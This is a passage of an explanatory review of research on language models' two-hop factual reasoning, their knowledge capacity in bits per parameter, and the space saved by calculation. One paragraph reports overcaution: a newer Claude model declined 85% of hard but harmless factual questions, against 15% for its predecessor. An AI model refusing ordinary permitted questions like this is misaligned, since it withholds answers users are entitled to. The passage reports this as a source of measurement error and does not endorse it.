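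*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models resolve the two steps in the order of their layers. If researchers can sometimes find the final answer in a model's vectors in earlier layers than the bridge entity, the model may have used a shortcut, or it may combine clues about the answer without completing the first step.

### Comparing two facts

A model that compares two facts can look up both at the same time, because it doesn't need one to find the other. For example, to decide which of two people is older, it can look up both ages and then compare them.

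Wang and colleagues trained another transformer to compare 1,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, such as age, each with one of 20 possible values. This time, 10% of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a comparison. After long training, the model could use these facts in comparisons too, whereas the model trained to chain facts had failed completely in the equivalent test.

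The model could do this because the lower layers of the circuit retrieved one value at each entity's position and the upper layers compared the values. This meant that one copy of each fact in the lower layers was enough. The model stored the 10% in the same place as the other facts, so the upper layers could compare them in the same way.

This may help explain the uneven results of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies. Without writing anything down, their model compared birth months far better than the "luckiness" scores of fields of study. To compare birth months, it had to recall one fact about each person. To compare scores, it had to recall each person's field and then that field's score. The remainder question, on which the model also did poorly, requires the same chain of recall but no comparison.

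Dating a journal volume looks more like a comparison. The later layers need to hold the sum of 6 and 9, but not a second copy of any fact about *Polymer*. A question about the journal where a chemist published her first paper would be harder, because the model would have to identify the journal before looking up its founding date.

Wang and colleagues also tried a harder kind of comparison. They left the attribute values of some entities out of the training data and gave only comparisons between these entities and others. From the facts that A is younger than B and B is younger than C, for example, a model can infer that A is younger than C. They asked about pairs for which the model had to find two connecting entities among many facts.

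Their small transformer was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, scored no higher than 37.3% with the relevant facts in the prompt. But the small model had inferred most of the missing values during training, so it could answer a question by retrieving those values and comparing them. A correct answer to a question that seems to need a long chain of inferences may therefore depend on inferences the model made during training.

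### How a new fact becomes useful

A model that learns a new fact has to store it where other parts of the model can find and use it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on?*, studied how the parts that store a fact work with the parts that use it. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B, an open model, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and tested whether it could name the language people speak in John Doe's city.

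They divide the model's parts into three groups. Informative components hold the new fact. Upstream components turn the question into the input that retrieves this fact, here information about John Doe. Downstream components turn the retrieved output, Tokyo, into the answer, Japanese.

To find the informative components, the researchers put the new weights of one component into the old model and measured the improvement. If R is how well the old model answers the question, the score for component C is

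I = R(with C's new weights) − R.

The researchers found two main places where the model had stored new facts, one in earlier layers and one in later layers. The early copy helped when the new fact was the first step in a chain, as in the question about John Doe's city. The late copy helped when it was the second step, as when the researchers taught the model to associate a city with a person, then named a landmark and asked about the person associated with its city. So ordinary fine-tuning can store a fact in both places where it might be needed for a chain.

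These experiments used only 20 cities and 20 invented names, and measured how highly the model ranked the right answer among the relevant options, which is an easier test than asking it to produce the answer. The results show that a new fact influences the model's answers to related questions, but not that the model would usually get them right.

Feng and colleagues also asked how the upstream and downstream components come to work with a fact the model hasn't seen before. They suggest that the model learns to connect them during its original training, when it encounters text about the implications of facts it has already learned. Suppose it has learned that a certain writer lives in Paris and is then trained on the statement that people in her city speak French. This can strengthen a connection from where she lives to the language spoken there. If the model later learns that John Doe lives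 in Tokyo, it can use the same connection.

This explanation makes two predictions. The first is that a model can't learn to connect a fact with its implication if it sees the implication first. The researchers trained the model on a new kind of implication and found that it failed to generalise if all the facts came after their implications. The second prediction is that the connection is separate from the particular answers that helped to create it. By adding and subtracting weights, the researchers transferred the connection without those answers, which is good evidence that the model had learned something it could reuse.

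These results may also help explain why a model can link Nadia to Odersky but not Russ to Showing. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails because the bridge entity, Hay, has two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns that Hay was born in Showing. The vector that leads the model to write "Hay" may not be one it can use to look up facts about Hay.

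The original training gives the model plenty of practice with real entities, such as Scala or Tokyo, in both roles. This fits the fine-tuning experiments, in which chains across separate documents worked when the bridge entity was real and failed when it was fictional. It also fits Wang and colleagues' small model, which could chain invented facts only if it had practised using them in two-hop questions.

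None of these experiments combined two invented facts through a real bridge entity. An experiment could teach a model that Russ lives in Tokyo and that a baker named Hay has a shop there, then ask who has a bakery in Russ's city. If the model answers correctly, having a familiar bridge entity matters more than having one real fact.

### When the facts are in the prompt

When the prompt of a two-hop question contains both facts, a model doesn't have to retrieve either from its parameters. The question therefore tests whether the model can follow the link from one fact to the other, without testing where it stores facts.

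Even this can be difficult for small models. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then named three others and said which of the first three each was born in the same year as. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

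Almost all of the models scored within five points of that figure, except the transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the statements. He concludes that no model reliably beat guessing on what he considers about the simplest possible two-hop question.

The models could read the birth years reliably. When Allen-Zhu listed five people with their birth years and asked for one person's birth year, every model was at least 99% accurate without background text. The results were similar with other types of fact, wordings and answer formats.

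A missing second copy in the later layers can't explain these failures, because the models didn't need to recall anything about the people. Allen-Zhu thinks ordinary text doesn't provide enough practice at following links and recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training. The models had learned from text alone, without the further training that developers usually give a model before releasing it, so the results don't show how a finished product would perform.

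Finished models do much better. In *ImplicitHop*, the prompt contained the relevant chain of facts among 16 decoys, all with invented names. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models were at least 94% accurate with chains of up to three facts. When they had to chain facts from memory, they answered at most 64% of two-hop questions correctly. Their difficulty with remembered facts therefore can't come only from an inability to follow a chain.

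On longer chains, with six facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy still fell to 29%, and the other two models did no better than guessing. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can reliably track data over five or six hops without writing out any steps, so the limit probably depends a good deal on the model and the task.

The models in *ImplicitHop* did better when the prompt used real names, scoring 36% to 71% on chains of six facts. With real names, they could combine what was in the prompt with what they remembered. They might also have remembered a direct link between the first and last items, and so not needed to follow the whole chain.

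## How many facts fit in a model's parameters

To chain facts, a model may need a second copy of some of them in its later layers. Whether it has room for the extra copies depends on how much its parameters can hold. Researchers measure this capacity by training models on random facts.

### Measuring capacity with random facts

Suppose researchers invent 100 people and choose each person's birth city at random from a list of 256. Specifying one city takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so specifying all 100 takes 800 bits. One person's city gives no clue to another's, so a model has to store something about each person to do better than guessing.

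After training, the researchers record the probability p that the model assigns to each correct city. The model's remaining uncertainty about that city is −log₂ p bits. Subtracting this from the original 8 bits and adding up the results for all 100 people gives

bits held = Σ (8 + log₂ p).

If the model assigns probability 1 to the right city for 50 of the 100 people and equal probability to all 256 cities for the rest, it holds 50 × 8 = 400 bits. If it instead narrows every person's city to four equally likely candidates, including the right one, it holds 100 × 6 = 600 bits. It would then name the right city only about 25 times out of 100 despite storing more information, which is why researchers count bits instead of right answers. A model that held these 600 bits in 300 parameters would store 2 bits per parameter.

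Allen-Zhu and Li's *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), a companion to their birthday experiments, gives another reason the facts must be random. If a designer knew the list in advance, they could build it into the network's structure, and the network could output it without any adjustable parameters. A limit per parameter only makes sense if the list could have been any one of a great many possible lists.

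### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity with invented biographies. They drew each person's details at random, so the number of options determines how many bits each detail contains:

| Detail | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
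| Total | | 47.59 |

The model also has to learn which names occur in the data. If there are 1 million people and 160 million possible names, this adds about log₂ 160 = 7.3 bits per person. A million biographies therefore contain about 55 million bits.

The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on the biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different wordings. The models could store slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and never more than 2.3, regardless of the number and width of their layers. They learned almost all the facts when this required storing no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. By that rule, a million of these biographies would need a model with about 30 million parameters.

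The models could also use most of what they had stored to answer questions. After training on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half nearly as accurately as they completed the original biographies. Only models at the limit did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2. However, the models only had to state the facts to answer these questions, and the birthday experiments showed that a model may be able to state a fact but not calculate with it.

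When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so rare facts effectively take up twice as much room. Varying the wording didn't use up extra capacity. Models that saw each biography in only one wording stored slightly less, which the researchers attribute to capacity wasted on memorising sentence structure.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested quantisation, which means rounding a model's parameters so that each takes up less computer memory. They trained the models with 16-bit numbers. Rounding these to 8 bits had almost no effect, even in models at their peak capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit number can hold at most 8 bits, so the models at their peak were using about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. They tried only one rounding method, applied after training,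 and suggest that a model might do better at 4 bits if the rounding were part of its training.

Removing all the MLP layers hardly changed how many bits models stored per parameter after 1,000 exposures. This is surprising because much earlier work found facts in MLP layers, but it agrees with the evidence that attention layers can store facts too. After only 100 exposures, models without MLP layers stored less than two-thirds as much per parameter as models with them, so MLP layers may matter mainly because they learn facts faster.

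### Random strings and random labels

Morris and colleagues got their higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter from random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so N strings contained

N × 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704N bits.

One of their models had 6.86 million parameters and stored at most 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings. That is 3.65 bits per parameter.

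The paper's capacity measurements come from models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The researchers used larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to test a related prediction about how easily someone could tell whether a text was in the training data. A later version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, still gives 3.6 bits per parameter.

Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the models' average storage capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so they used very little of the added precision for storage.

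The lowest estimate, from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, comes from small transformers with two layers. Each example looked like a division problem, with two numbers and an operator, but had a random answer. The measure counts only what the model knows about the answer y, given the problem x:

bits held = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p(y | x)),

where V is the number of possible answers. As the models grew, their capacity followed a straight line of about 0.785 bits per parameter plus 625 bits. For example, 6,328 problems with 115 possible answers contain about 43,300 bits, so a model would need roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise them.

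### Why the estimates differ

The three estimates come from quite different experiments:

| Study | What the model learned | Models | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 1 million to 500 million parameters | About 2, or 1 with less practice |
| Morris and colleagues | Strings of random tokens | 100,000 to 20 million parameters | About 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random answers to short problems | Two layers, 10 to 1,000 numbers per vector | About 0.8 |

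Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come from the amount of training. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so a model learning 35,700 strings would see each one about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for a fact in the biographies. With 4 million and 8 million strings, a model saw each string only about 500 or 250 times, and in total it memorised roughly 80% and 55% as much as it did from smaller datasets. Morris and colleagues expected these totals to keep rising with more training, but Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would add much in their own set-up.

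The experiments also count different things. With random strings, every token counts towards the total. With biographies, only the facts count, although the model also has to learn how English sentences express them. With random labels, only one answer per problem counts, although the model has to tell thousands of similar problems apart. These differences would shift the estimates in the direction observed, but we can't tell how much each contributes. Researchers could find out by training the same models for equally long on all three kinds of data.

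The number of bits per parameter depends on which parameters researchers count. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out parameters for tokens that never appear in their biographies, so they count 88 million parameters in the smallest standard GPT-2 model instead of 124 million. With the full count, 2 bits per parameter would become about 1.4.

The fairest comparisons are therefore between models in the same study, such as models trained on each fact 100 times and 1,000 times, or models with 8-bit and 4-bit parameters. The biographies are the closest match to facts that a model learns from ordinary sentences, so a range of 1 to 2 bits per parameter seems more appropriate than 3.6. Applying even that range to larger models is a big extrapolation, because none of these studies measured the capacity of a model with more than 500 million parameters.

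### Memorisation, generalisation and rules

Morris and colleagues separate what a model has learned from ordinary text into generalisation, which is information about how such text works in general, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular texts in its training data. They measure the second part against their reference model:

unintended memorisation = log₂ [max(p, r) / r],

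where p is the probability that the model assigns to a text and r is the probability that the reference assigns to it. If r is 1/1,024 and p is 1/64, the reference needs 10 bits to specify the text and the model needs only 6, so the model has memorised 4 bits. If p is lower than r, the model counts as having memorised nothing about the text.

When the researchers trained models on web text, unintended memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the data exceeded the models' capacity, then fell as the models began to generalise. The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of passages and checked whether the models completed them exactly. When the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training data. A model that reproduces a training passage may therefore be predicting it from general patterns rather than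 having memorised it.

The models still memorised some unusual passages. One model with 20 million parameters, trained on mostly English text, could reproduce a whole Japanese passage from a single token. Patterns in English are little help in predicting Japanese text, so the model had to store the passage.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter limits how much information it can hold, but not how many questions it can answer. For example, each biography gives the city where the person works, which is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Allen-Zhu and Li leave this city out of the information total because it follows from the employer. A million biographies contain a million statements about where people work, but a model only needs to learn the locations of 263 headquarters.

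A table that a rule generates contains no more information than the rule and its inputs, however many rows it has. A division table with random answers needs new information for every entry, unlike a real one of the same size. The capacity estimates are limits on incompressible information, meaning information that a model can't derive from anything else.

A model may still fail to use a rule. It could store each person's workplace separately, just as it could store a second copy of a fact for two-hop questions. This would use up parameters without adding bits of information, so the model would appear to have less capacity. The measurements show how much distinct information a model has stored, but not how efficiently it has arranged it.

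### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

Developers of commercial models often don't reveal how many parameters their models have. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the number from how many obscure facts a model knows. (This is a different Li from Allen-Zhu's co-author.)

The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. Many ask for the year in which a university, museum or journal began, and others ask about little-known computer scientists. Li removed questions whose answers a model could work out by a rule, such as arithmetic on years. He set the levels using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. He dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, since these were often ambiguous.

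He then tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters) + constant.

Each tenfold increase in parameter count adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The fitted line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy, and it can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

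To check the method, Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. But the method estimated about 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that Nvidia had trained further, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

Some models divide their layers into sections called experts and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. This agrees with the biography experiments, in which models with 32 experts used under 9% of their parameters for each token but still stored about three-quarters as much per parameter as ordinary models.

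Li argues that the test sets a lower limit on a model's size because storing facts takes parameters. But storing only the tested facts would take very few. He estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits, so 1,400 of them would contain 12,600 bits and fit in 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Li's estimates of model size also depend on the assumption that a model which knows these facts knows a vast number of equally obscure ones. A small model trained intensively on the databases from which he took his questions could score as well as a much larger one.

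Refusals distort the results in the other direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. At the fifth level of difficulty, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older one. The estimates for Claude Opus also fell, from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li thinks refusals caused these drops, rather than a reduction in model size, and treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower limits.

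Written reasoning can have an even larger effect. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 percentage points, which on Li's line corresponds to a twelvefold increase in size, although the parameters are the same. This is an extreme case, since the average gain across 30 pairs of this kind was only 2.3 points, but it shows how far off a size estimate can be when a small change in accuracy corresponds to a large change in size.

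The estimates also depend on how answers are scored. Li reports that two outside reviewers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the code for an earlier version scored the levels differently from the written description, and that the estimates for leading models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. He removed the penalty in response. In his own tests, different penalties fit the models of known size about equally well but changed the estimates for commercial models by a factor of 2 or 3. The largest estimates are also the least reliable, because very few models of known size have a trillion parameters or more.

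The test therefore gives a rough idea of a model's size, but it is too imprecise to calculate how many bits per parameter a commercial model stores. That calculation would also be circular if the parameter count were itself estimated from the model's knowledge.

Li found that models gave the correct founding years of journals about 20 percentage points more often than he would have expected from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each journal. He suggests that this is because citations mention journals and publication years so often. This fits the earlier suggestion, in the *Polymer* example, that a model could learn from citations what number to add to each volume.

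### Are large models full?

A modern model can't come close to memorising its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold only about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. But much of the text is repetitive or predictable, so we can't infer from this ratio whether the model has run out of room for facts.

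Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with about 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 14 billion bits, and they believe that the roughly 20 billion words in these sources contain less than that. This is an informal guess, which assumes less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. A real model also has to learn from many other sources and use some of its parameters for language and reasoning.

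A model may fail to learn a fact even when it has plenty of room, so wrong answers to the obscure questions don't prove that models are full. Larger models answer more of these questions, and even the best answered only about 22% to 28% at the hardest level, but both results could also occur if models had room to spare.

Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated this by training models on a mix of useful biographies and junk. The junk, seven-eighths of the text, was biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models had stored only one-twentieth as much useful information as models trained without junk. They still had room for much more, because they had stored so little of the junk. After 1,000 exposures, they had stored about three-quarters as much useful information as the models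 without junk had after 100.

The junk slowed learning without using up much space. When the junk instead covered only 1,000 people and was repeated many times, it did no harm. Putting a special marker before each useful biography reduced the loss after 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Web text probably contains many facts that appear only once or twice, so slow learning may explain much of what large models can't recall.

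Li's comparison of older and newer models offers some evidence that a model's size limits how many facts it can store. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on obscure facts at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the older models had a lot of unused capacity, one might expect better training to have let newer models of the same size store more facts.

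But the comparison can't rule out a substantial improvement. The upper end of the 95% range is 0.33 points a month, which over a year is equivalent to making a model about 1.8 times as large. Newer models may also decline to answer more often, as some versions of Claude do, which would hide an improvement. The result is much stronger evidence against the claim, known as the Densing Law, that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every 3.5 months. The comparison shows that this isn't true of obscure facts, though it may be true of reasoning.

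Large models may well be short of room for rare facts, but none of this evidence establishes it. A direct test would add random facts to a model's training and measure how many of the earlier facts it can still recall. Researchers would need to keep training on the original data as well, since a model can forget facts just because they no longer appear in training. A model with spare room should learn the new facts and keep the old ones, while a full model should lose roughly one bit of old information for every new bit it stores, unless it starts storing information more compactly. Training a larger model the same way would show whether extra room prevents the loss.

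Quantisation offers an easier test. In the biography experiments, models at peak capacity lost about two-thirds of their stored information when the researchers rounded their parameters to 4 bits. If a large model kept nearly all of its obscure facts after the same rounding, it was probably storing much less than 2 bits per parameter beforehand. Researchers would have to test recall of those facts directly, because a model can remain good at most tasks while losing facts that people rarely ask about.

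## How much space calculation saves

A model that calculates its answers still has to store the facts it starts from and the operation it applies to them. It saves space only if these take up less space than a table of the answers. The examples in this section assume that a model holds about 2 bits per parameter, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies.

### The years of journal volumes

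Suppose 1,000 journals have each published 50 volumes, one a year, and it takes 7 bits to specify a year. Storing the years of all 50,000 volumes separately would take 350,000 bits, or 175,000 parameters. Storing only the founding years would take 7,000 bits, or 3,500 parameters, but the model would also need an adder to calculate the others.

An adder can easily take up more space than the table it replaces. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons. Each has about 12,300 parameters, three for each of the 4,096 numbers in the model's vectors. Together they have about 344,000, nearly twice as many as the full table of years. A much smaller adder may be possible, but if this one only dated journals, a table would take up less space. But the same neurons also help with plain sums, months and hours, so using them for journals takes little extra space.

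A model that calculates must also store any exceptions, such as a year in which a journal published two volumes. If each exception takes about 7 bits and every journal has ten of them, they add 70,000 bits. Calculation would still need less than a quarter of the table's space, not counting the adder.

These amounts are tiny for a large model. The full table of years would take up 0.0025% of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters, so saving space on one subject like this makes little difference, though it could matter more across many subjects.

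Plain addition is different because the number of possible sums grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A table for every pair of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries of about 11 bits each and needs 5.5 million parameters. For numbers below 10,000, the table has 100 million entries of about 14.3 bits each and needs roughly 715 million parameters, a tenth of those in the same 7-billion-parameter model.

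### Answers to two-hop questions

Suppose there are 10,000 people, and each has 10 relations to others in the group, such as a mother and a boss. Identifying one person takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. That makes 100,000 single facts to store, but a million two-hop questions, such as who Bob's mother's boss is.

An ordinary model may need to hold each fact twice to answer these questions without writing anything down, because layers that have already run can't look up a second fact. With N people and R relations, the costs are:

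| How the model answers | Bits needed | Bits in this example | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chains facts that it holds once | NR log₂ N | 1.3 million | 0.7 million |
| It chains facts that it holds twice | 2NR log₂ N | 2.7 million | 1.3 million |
| It stores every two-hop answer | NR² log₂ N | 13.3 million | 6.6 million |

Chaining takes a fifth of the space of a full table, even with two copies of every fact. The saving shrinks with fewer relations, and with only two, a table of two-hop answers would be no larger than two copies of the facts. For chains of three facts with 10 relations, three copies of the facts would take about 4 million bits, and a table of answers would take about 133 million.

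But a model doesn't need a full table if most of the questions never come up. The extra copy of the facts takes as much space as the answers to 100,000 two-hop questions, a tenth of all the possible ones. If the training text contains fewer than 100,000 of these answers, storing them separately takes less space than storing the facts again. For real people and places, most possible two-hop questions probably never appear in any text.

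### Working out how many copies a model holds

Storing answers takes so much more space than calculating them that the amount a model can learn may reveal which it does. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this idea on small models trained from scratch.

They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people and four properties: birth city, birth date, employer and university. They chose the relations at random so that no fact gave a clue to another. For example, a person's "child" didn't have that person as a "parent". The models had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters, and most had four layers. The training data included every fact as a simple question, along with ten times as many two-hop questions.

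The researchers also counted the information needed to learn which names occur in the data, since they drew each name from 400 billion possibilities. For 10,000 people, one copy of the facts plus the names takes about 2.6 million bits, leaving out the four properties. Two copies take 4.9 million bits, and a full table of two-hop answers takes 38.8 million. At 2 bits per parameter, the full table would need a model with about 19 million parameters, larger than any they trained. A model with 3 million parameters that answered nearly all the questions would therefore have to be chaining facts.

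Most of their models made some mistakes, so they needed a way to convert a model's accuracy into bits. If the model chains two facts, the probability it gives to the right answer is about

q = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)/N,

where p₁ is the probability it gives to the right person in the middle and p₂ is the probability it gives to the right answer once it has that person. The last term covers the small chance that the wrong person leads to the right answer. For example, if q is 0.25 and the model is equally sure of both facts, p₁ and p₂ are each about 0.5. The model is then missing 1 bit of each fact, so it holds about 12.3 of the 13.3 bits.

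Johnston and colleagues calculated how much information each model held, assuming it used a particular method, and compared that amount with 2 bits per parameter. For models that answered directly, the assumption of two copies fitted far better than one copy or a full table. The smallest models had learned little more than how to guess. Larger models came close to 2 bits per parameter, until they ran out of facts to learn and the amount they held levelled off.

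Models that wrote down the name of the intermediate person before answering learned more than they could have by storing every fact twice, and came closer to the amount expected with one copy. This makes sense because the next forward pass can use the written name from its first layer. A chain of thought can therefore nearly halve the space a model needs for two-hop questions.

These results depend on the 2-bit figure, which the researchers didn't fully reproduce. When they trained similar models only on simple questions, the models held about 1.6 bits per parameter. If that is the true limit, two copies of every fact would take more space than the best two-hop models had, and some facts might have only one copy. A model might also hold one copy but learn it less efficiently when it has to answer two-hop questions directly. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much when they saw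 each fact less often, and a similar loss here could be mistaken for duplication. But Johnston and colleagues kept training until the models had almost stopped improving, typically for about 10 million steps, which counts against this explanation.

A separate test supports the idea of two copies. The researchers removed some two-hop questions from the training data but kept all the simple ones. For example, they removed every two-hop question that involved a mother, so the models learned who everyone's mother was only from simple questions. The models then couldn't answer two-hop questions about mothers. The models could answer a new two-hop question only if they had seen each of its two facts used in the same position in other two-hop questions. This result is expected if a model learns a separate copy of the facts for each step.

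Models that wrote down the middle step gave less consistent results on these tests. If they needed only one copy of each fact, they should have handled all of the removed questions, but they never handled two-hop questions starting with people who had been missing from that position. For several other kinds of removed question, only some models succeeded. The researchers suspect that the models had learned that certain names rarely appear in certain positions. A model may therefore have the fact it needs in the right place and still not use it.

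Probing didn't support the idea of two copies. Johnston and colleagues trained probes to identify the person in the middle from the model's activations. They expected this to be easier in models that chained facts than in models that had memorised the answers, but saw no clear difference. In the largest model, the best probe for the person in the middle had an error score of 3.67, compared with 3.76 for a person linked to the starting person by another relation. A probe with no information would score 6.47.

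This doesn't necessarily contradict the capacity results. Geva and colleagues found that GPT models add many facts about a subject to its vector, whatever the question. If these small models do the same, Bob's vector would contain his mother, his boss and his friends even if the model weren't chaining facts. An intervention would be a better test of whether it is.

### Models that ran out of room for a better method

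In another experiment, a shortage of space seems to have stopped small models from learning to chain facts. Johnston and colleagues gave each person four relations instead of 17, but still used ten two-hop questions for every simple one. The models memorised two-hop answers separately and did little better than guessing on the simple questions. They couldn't answer any of the two-hop questions the researchers had held back, and the amount they learned was close to what a lookup table would allow.

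The mix of questions helps explain this. With four relations, there are four times as many two-hop questions as simple ones, but two-hop questions appear ten times as often. Improving the answer to a two-hop question therefore reduces the total error 2.5 times as much as improving the answer to a simple one. With 17 relations, it reduces the error only about 0.6 times as much.

The models began by memorising two-hop answers, which filled the available space in a small model. To learn the single facts, the model would have had to give up some of those answers. Its error would have risen before it fell, and training avoids changes that increase the error. Johnston and colleagues call these models "trapped" because they had enough room to do much better by chaining facts. Two copies of the facts would have taken about half the space of the table of two-hop answers.

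A small model may therefore never learn to calculate, even when calculation would save space. It may need some spare room to learn the facts and the method while it still relies on the table.

### Derived facts that took up extra space

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether small models save space on facts that they could work out. Using a database of real companies, they trained models to give each company's founding date or longitude, as well as the gap between two companies' dates or longitudes.

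In one version, the gaps were between companies whose dates the model was also learning, so it could have calculated the gaps from the dates. In the other, the gaps involved different companies, so the model had to memorise them separately. A model that calculated the gaps should have done better in the first version, because it would have had less to store. But the models memorised about the same share of the facts in both versions.

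Learning both which person represents a company and which company that person represents took the models about as much space as learning unrelated facts, so they didn't save space by storing a fact in one direction and using it in the other. They did save space on a company's type and its type code. Once a model has learned which code goes with each type, it can use that link for every company.

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) found a similar saving with invented people in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. When they made family members more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could learn the same number of facts. So models can use a simple pattern in what they store to save space, even if they don't learn to subtract one stored date from another.

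Subtraction was probably harder in Lu and colleagues' experiment because the model had to recall two facts exactly and combine them in a single forward pass. Some of the longitudes had six decimal places, and only exact answers counted. The experiment also had only as many gaps as single facts, so calculating the gaps could save at most about half the space. In the journal example, the model needs to recall only one number, the founding year, which replaces 50 separate years. A better comparison would train a model on both plain sums and journal volumes, then vary the number of volumes per journal.

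### Longer chains

A table grows quickly as chains get longer, and so does the amount of training a model needs to learn to do without one. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on 500 invented people with 20 kinds of relation. They increased the number of training questions in stages until the models could answer more than 80% of new ones:

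| Facts in the chain | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

These are the smallest amounts the researchers tried that worked. With half as many training questions, accuracy was only 4.9% for chains of three facts and 6.3% for chains of four. Starting with short chains and adding longer ones later reduced the number of questions needed, but that number still grew with chain length.

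The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the number of facts in the chain. Yao and colleagues kept the chain at four facts but used only one relation for each of the first two steps. This left far fewer ways to combine the facts, and 20,000 questions were enough.

The models had plenty of room to memorise the answers to their training questions. In the longest chains, the answer was always one of 100 people, so 2 million answers contained about 13 million bits. The smallest GPT-2 model has at least 88 million parameters, enough to store those answers even at 1 bit per parameter. Yet the models answered all of the new questions correctly, so a model can learn to chain facts even when it has room to memorise the answers.

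This experiment doesn't test whether models need extra copies of facts, because the model needed each fact in only one place. Yao and colleagues arranged the people in groups, and every question started in the bottom group and moved up one group at each step, so a given fact always came at the same step. When they probed the model trained on four-fact chains, the people in the middle of the chain appeared in order, each in a deeper layer than the last. They also proved that, for this kind of lookup, the number of layers has to increase with the length of the chain.

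In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that predicts how large a model must be to work out new facts. They trained models on networks of items joined by labelled links, with some links missing. A model could work out the missing links from rules such as "a father's father is a grandfather". For each missing link, it had to choose the right item from ten options.

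For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest model that reached the lowest error on the missing links. Larger models could do equally well but sometimes did worse after long training. The size of this smallest model grew with a measure of the network's complexity that the researchers call graph search entropy:

H = N(log λ + Hᵣ).

N is the number of items, log λ measures the uncertainty about the next item when someone follows links at random, and Hᵣ measures the uncertainty about which kind of link comes next. If every item has eight links, all of different kinds, λ is 8, so log₂ λ and Hᵣ are both 3 bits. With 1,000 items, the entropy is 6,000 bits.

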